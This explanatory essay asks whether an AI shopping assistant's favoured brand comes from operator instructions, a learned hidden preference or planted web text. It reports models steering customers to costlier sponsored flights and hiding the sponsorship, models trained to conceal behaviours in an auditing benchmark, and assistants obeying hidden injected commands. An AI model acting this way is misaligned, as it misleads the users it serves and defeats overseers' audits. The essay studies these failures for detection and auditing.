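Researchers can study how an operator's interest affects a model's answers by writing that interest into the model's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in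 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a learned preference for a particular airline can't explain these rates.

In a further test they varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted this equation:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c − s) / w + γ × r × s)

Here c and s are the prices of the cheap and the sponsored flight, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ turns the total into a probability. The coefficient β measures how much the customer's loss matters, γ how much the company's gain matters, and α the tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either. This last tendency was substantial in most models. Most models also responded to the customer's loss, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. So in many cases the models seem to have favoured sponsors because the instructions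 mentioned them, without weighing how much the company would earn.

Labeling a product "sponsored" slightly reduced its sales in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, but using the word in the operator's instructions led most of Wu and colleagues' models to recommend a much worse deal. The studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that models treat a label as evidence about a product and an instruction as a reason to promote it.

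*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four sponsorship experiments on twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A preference that comes from instructions may therefore be quite shallow, but the request protects only users who know to make it.

A sponsored recommendation doesn't always leave the user worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could exchange their book for a dollar, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments found no clear loss on that one measure of value.

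These studies show how models act on an interest that researchers gave them, not whether a commercial assistant has one. Reading the assistant's instructions wouldn't settle that either, because a model can be made to favor a brand without an instruction. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers influence over the parts of a model's internal activity associated with their brands. Strengthening that activity made the brand more prominent in the answers. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't distinguish this from a preference learned in training.

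### Auditing for hidden preferences

A learned preference could be narrow enough that ordinary tests miss it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor finds hidden behaviours known to be present. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including subtle self-promotion and a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit it. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

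Audits using only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. On the models with the most resistant kind of training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Some behaviours were hard to find because they appeared only with certain users. For example, one model gave researchers at a particular company nothing but praise and treated everybody else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write users' messages, some of which mentioned that company.

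A clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden preference. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a model has one, and audits never raise a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden preference is still 0.645 / 1.645, or 39%, if the detection rate is 35.5%. With a 22.2% detection rate it is 44%. A stronger auditor might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues say that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Audits of this kind also look for causes inside the model, so they would not find a page that somebody planted on the web.

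### Asking the model why

The available evidence suggests that the assistant's own explanation of why it chose Norvale would be unreliable, though asking for one would be much simpler. Khan and colleagues asked models which sources they preferred, compared the replies with the models' choices in realistic tasks, and found that agreement varied widely. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer news sources with fewer followers when asked, but favored those with more followers in the tasks.

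When a listing had no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both products the same suitable price. If the missing price had been the whole reason, and the products were otherwise equal, the favoured shop should then have won about half the time. With Tulu 3 8B, its win rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so the stated reason accounted for much of the preference. With Qwen3.5 27B, the rate fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so the reason accounted for little of it.

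Models can also omit the most relevant reason for what they suggest. In Wu and colleagues' study, when customers asked for a specific flight and the models brought up a sponsored alternative, the models failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to favour sponsors, left it out in 98% of such cases.

Pressing a model to confess can produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. This sent the auditor after false leads and lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models are also poor judges of manipulated answers. Chen and colleagues found that the models in SearchGEO rated their own manipulated answers more highly than an independent judge did.

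Longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on web pages designed to steer their choices. More reasoning changed which kinds of influence worked best, but did not remove the bias. In Wu and colleagues' study, reasoning made models 17.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the sponsored flight to well-off customers. An investigator can still use a model's explanation of its choice as a hypothesis, by changing the stated factor and checking whether the choice changes.

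### Failed objective or obedient model?

Even if an investigator proves that a planted command caused a recommendation, people disagree about what went wrong. One view is that the model did what developers had trained it to do, which is follow instructions. On this view, nothing in the model has changed, and it would rank kettles properly again if the page were removed. It mistakenly treated the command as coming from someone entitled to give it instructions. Rankers that follow instructions well also tend to obey planted commands, which supports this view.

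View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* raises a similar objection, that the sponsorship study shows only that models follow instructions, and adds that a well-off traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline. The objection has some force, because the operator did ask for sponsored flights to have priority. But the same request led models to recommend sponsored flights at rates from 28% to 83%, so they differed in how they balanced it against the customer's interests. Obedience also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended sponsored flights more often when Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer.

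Sometimes it isn't clear that the model made a mistake. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a five-question algebra quiz with a sixth question hidden in the file's text, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth question. Codex did so while stating that it treated notes addressed to AI systems as content, not instructions. Neither assistant complied with the other hidden requests, such as one involving a cryptographic signature. Howard considers this a failure because the hidden text enlarged the assignment, but a teacher who asks for a complete answer sheet might well want an answer to a question that failed to print. Howard ran each condition only once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

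The opposing view is that the objective belongs to the whole system and includes whose instructions it should follow. The operator never gave kettle sellers any authority over the ranking. A shop assistant who obeyed a supplier's note on a box would be doing the job badly. A system can also follow instructions without obeying the pages it reads. The agents in SearchGEO carried out their users' requests and almost never followed hidden commands, although false evidence misled them far more often.

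The second view is better for judging a product, because the shopper gets the wrong kettle either way. The first is more useful for predicting what the model will do next. A model that recommended Norvale because a page told it to would probably obey the same command for another brand, whereas a model with a learned preference would keep choosing Norvale. Obeying the page is evidence that the model handles authority poorly, but almost no evidence that it prefers a particular brand.

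### Blaming the wrong cause

Safety evaluators can wrongly blame either planted text or the system itself. Suppose they apply the removal test to 100 assistants with suspicious favourites, with the same invented probabilities as before and no honest pages. They blame planted text if the recommendation disappears and the system if it doesn't.

| Real cause | Evaluators blame planted text | Evaluators blame the system |
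|---|---|---|
| Planted text (30 assistants) | 27 | 3 |
| Operator's interest or learned preference (70 assistants) | 7 | 63 |

About a fifth of the cases that evaluators blame on planted text (7 of 34) are caused by biases in the system. If attackers spread their claims over several pages, removing one page will expose only 30% of the attacks, so the evaluators will miss 21 of the 30. A quarter of the assistants they then call biased (21 of 84) will have been manipulated by planted text.

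A developer who wrongly blames the model might retrain it to avoid Norvale. This would punish a brand that may have had nothing to do with the planted text, and leave the assistant vulnerable to text planted for other sellers. The mistake is most likely when evaluators let a model search the live web during a test for hidden loyalties, because a page they never see can produce the behaviour they are looking for. Saving every page the model reads would let them repeat the test without the suspicious ones.

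If investigators wrongly blame planted text, a real bias goes uncorrected. Operators have a reason to accept this explanation because it puts the fault outside the company. Evidence for it is also easy to find, since sellers publish promotional pages for so many products that an investigator will probably find one for whichever brand the assistant favours, even if the page had no influence. Real biases are common. All of Song and colleagues' agents favoured some websites over others, and models that screen job applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves.

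An operator can run nearly all the tests that distinguish these causes, since it controls the instructions, the search results and often the model. Outsiders usually control only the question. If the developer sells access to the same model, outsiders can give it neutral pages about several kettles, without the operator's instructions. If it favours Norvale, and still does after they swap the brand names, the preference is probably in the model. If the preference disappears, the cause is more likely to be the operator's instructions or the pages the assistant retrieved. Outsiders would need the operator's records to find out which.
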